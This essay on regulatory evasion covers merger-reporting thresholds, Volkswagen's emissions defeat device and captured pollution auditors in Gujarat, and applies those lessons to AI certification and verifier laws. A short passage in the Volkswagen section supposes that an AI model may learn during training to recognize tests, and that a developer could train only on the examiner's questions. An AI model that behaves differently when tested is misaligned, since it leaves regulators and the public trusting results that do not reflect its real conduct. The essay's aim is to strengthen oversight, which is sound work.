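A rule that applies only above a size threshold gives firms a reason to stay below it. Since 1976, US law has required companies to notify the antitrust agencies of large mergers and wait before completing them. A smaller merger is still illegal if it substantially reduces competition, but companies don't have to report it.

In 2001 Congress raised the main threshold for reporting mergers from $10–15 million to $50 million. In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) compared the newly exempt deals with larger ones that still had to be reported. Investigations of the exempt deals fell to almost zero, and the number of them that were between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann attributes practically all of the rise to firms responding to the weaker scrutiny.

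Truth on the Market's *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (2019) pointed out that more mergers don't necessarily mean more harm. Research has since found harm in one industry, American dialysis clinics. Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger* explains that dialysis mergers exempt from reporting almost completely escaped enforcement, concentrated local markets and made care worse. Requiring every dialysis merger between 1996 and 2017 to be reported would have produced about $2 billion in benefits for $10 million in costs.

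Some companies also appear to adjust their deals to fit the threshold. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021) describes research in which prices rose after such acquisitions, as did the share prices of the buyer's competitors. The rise in competitors' share prices suggests that the deals allowed everyone in the market to charge more, since competitors should have suffered if the deals had only made the buyer more efficient.

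In the drug industry, a company sometimes buys a smaller one to shut down a competing drug before it reaches patients. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, in *Killer Acquisitions*, estimate that this describes about 6 percent of the acquisitions they studied. A disproportionate number fell just below the threshold for reporting a deal to antitrust authorities. The clustering alone doesn't show that buyers were evading review, because an honest buyer may also lower the price slightly to avoid paperwork. But competing projects were also shut down more often after deals just below the threshold, which a wish to avoid paperwork wouldn't explain.

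Even a small gain can make it worthwhile for a company to stay below the threshold. *Stealth Mergers* (2024) reports that in 2020 the agencies investigated about 8.4 percent of deals valued up to $50 million above the threshold. Most buyers just above it therefore had little to fear, but a buyer whose deal was clearly harmful could remove nearly all of its risk by paying slightly less.

The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act has two such thresholds, $500 million in annual revenue and 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer could stop training just short of the computing threshold, or argue that part of the work belonged to a different model. Computing power may be easier to adjust than the price of a company, because a seller will resist a lower price but nobody loses if a developer gets the same result with less computing. The harm might not fall, since the number of operations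 is only a proxy for what a model can do.

### Software that recognized the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product that met the standard only while being tested. US regulators certified each model year based partly on laboratory tests, in which a car ran on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's software monitored readings such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on rollers. When the readings suggested a test, the software turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

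Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by attaching portable equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year before it admitted the truth in September 2015. By then it had put the software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

Chassang and Ortner drew a warning about pricing software from the emissions scandal, and it applies to AI generally. The laboratories measured the exhaust correctly, but the test failed because the company knew exactly what it looked like. A chatbot developer that knows which 5,000 questions an examiner will ask could similarly train its model to answer those and little else.

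Volkswagen's engineers wrote the cars' software to cheat, so regulators had people to punish and documents to find. But an AI model may learn during training to recognize tests without anyone intending it. Harsh penalties for fraud would not prevent this, because the developer may not know it has happened.

### Auditors who want to be hired again

Even a good test is useless if the tester lies about the result. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution could expect to lose the customer.

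Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in a randomized trial with 473 plants over two years. About half the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
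- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements, about a fifth of them.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when 59 percent actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't.

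The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, a modest but clear improvement. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an honest report. The limits and penalties hadn't changed, so better information alone was enough to make the plants pollute less. The trial combined several changes, so it can't show precisely how much each contributed.

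The Gujarat result counts against several AI schemes. California's SB 813 forbids tying a verifier's fee to the result, but it still lets the company choose the verifier. Gujarat's auditors didn't need a bonus to report favorably, because an unfavorable report could lose them the next year's contract. The draft federal act would likewise let each developer hire its own licensed verifier, twice a year.

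### Remedies and their limits

Random assignment would remove the incentive to please the customer, and it is probably the easiest part of the Gujarat system to copy. A state could collect fees from developers and pick each verifier at random from those qualified for the risk in question. This works less well if only three or four firms are qualified, because each will meet the same developer again and may hope to sell it other services. The state would have to ban verifiers from selling those services too. A developer could also no longer choose the verifier that understands its product best.

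Back-checks, in which someone independent repeats part of the work, catch habitual liars more reliably than occasional ones. If officials recheck a fifth of all reports, a verifier who files one false report has a 20 percent chance of having it rechecked, while one who files ten has an 89 percent chance of having at least one rechecked. But a back-check requires something that two people can measure in the same way, as when an engineer puts a second probe in a chimney. With AI, officials could rerun a test, preferably with new questions the developer hasn't seen, but two competent reviewers may honestly disagree about a safety case. Repeating the laboratory test would not have caught Volkswagen either. Engineers needed to measure the car on the road, and the equivalent for AI is to compare test results with records of real use.

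Certificates can also expire. This limits the damage from an outdated test, but it does little against a firm that can cheat every time, as Volkswagen did when it obtained new certificates for its diesel cars year after year. Expiry also raises the cost of certification, which burdens small companies most. If the startup with the wound program had to spend $1 million every year, it would be even less likely to apply.

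A lawmaker can take away a certificate's legal protection if the developer concealed something. On its own this is a weak threat, because it only puts the developer in the position it would have been in without the certificate. Suppose hiding a defect saves a developer $5 million and the authority discovers one such case in ten. The developer gains on average unless discovery costs it more than $50 million. The law therefore needs a separate penalty for concealment, or a much better chance of discovering it. An honest developer should keep its protection if it reports a defect as soon as it finds one, because otherwise it will have a reason not to look for defects.

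Merger law has a similar rule against arranging a deal to avoid reporting. HSF Kramer's *When is a transaction that avoids HSR a transaction for avoidance* (2026) describes a case in which investors had an investment bank buy shares for them so that their own holdings stayed below the threshold. The government attributed the bank's purchases to the investors and obtained judgments against them. An AI law could similarly add up the computing operations of related training runs. The rule doesn't help when a company actually stays below the threshold, such as when a buyer pays $1 million less.

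Insurance could give the examiner a financial reason to be strict. A verifier collects its fee whether or not the product later hurts someone, but an insurer pays for the damage. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that a specialized insurer covering the main AI developers for catastrophes could improve their safety, if lawmakers required the insurance and designed the requirement carefully. Trout works for a company that insures AI, and the argument rests on theory and on insurers' mixed record in other industries. Some insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for research, while others have underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged them to comply superficially and hide information.

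The broadest remedy is to keep a general ban in force alongside certification, so that passing the test doesn't excuse the harm. For example, US law prohibits devices that defeat cars' emissions controls, so Volkswagen couldn't defend itself by pointing to its certificates. Medical devices offer some evidence that liability can serve the same purpose. When the FDA moved devices from the middle class to the least regulated one, their makers lost a legal defense based on compliance with its requirements. Rogers found that serious injuries and malfunctions then fell. The improvement was concentrated among larger firms, which can't escape a big judgment by going bankrupt. When the FDA later deregulated other devices whose makers had already lost the defense, safety didn't change, which suggests that liability made the difference. These were mature, fairly low-risk products, though, so the result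 doesn't show that lawsuits could replace testing for a new and dangerous AI model.

Enforcing a general ban also requires someone to notice violations. Harmful mergers below the reporting threshold were always illegal, but the agencies almost never investigated them because they rarely heard of them. Outsiders exposed Volkswagen's cheating because they could rent a diesel car and measure its exhaust. AI developers hold most of the evidence about how their systems behave in use, so a ban that backs up the certificate would have little effect unless developers also had to report serious incidents and let independent researchers test the products they sell.
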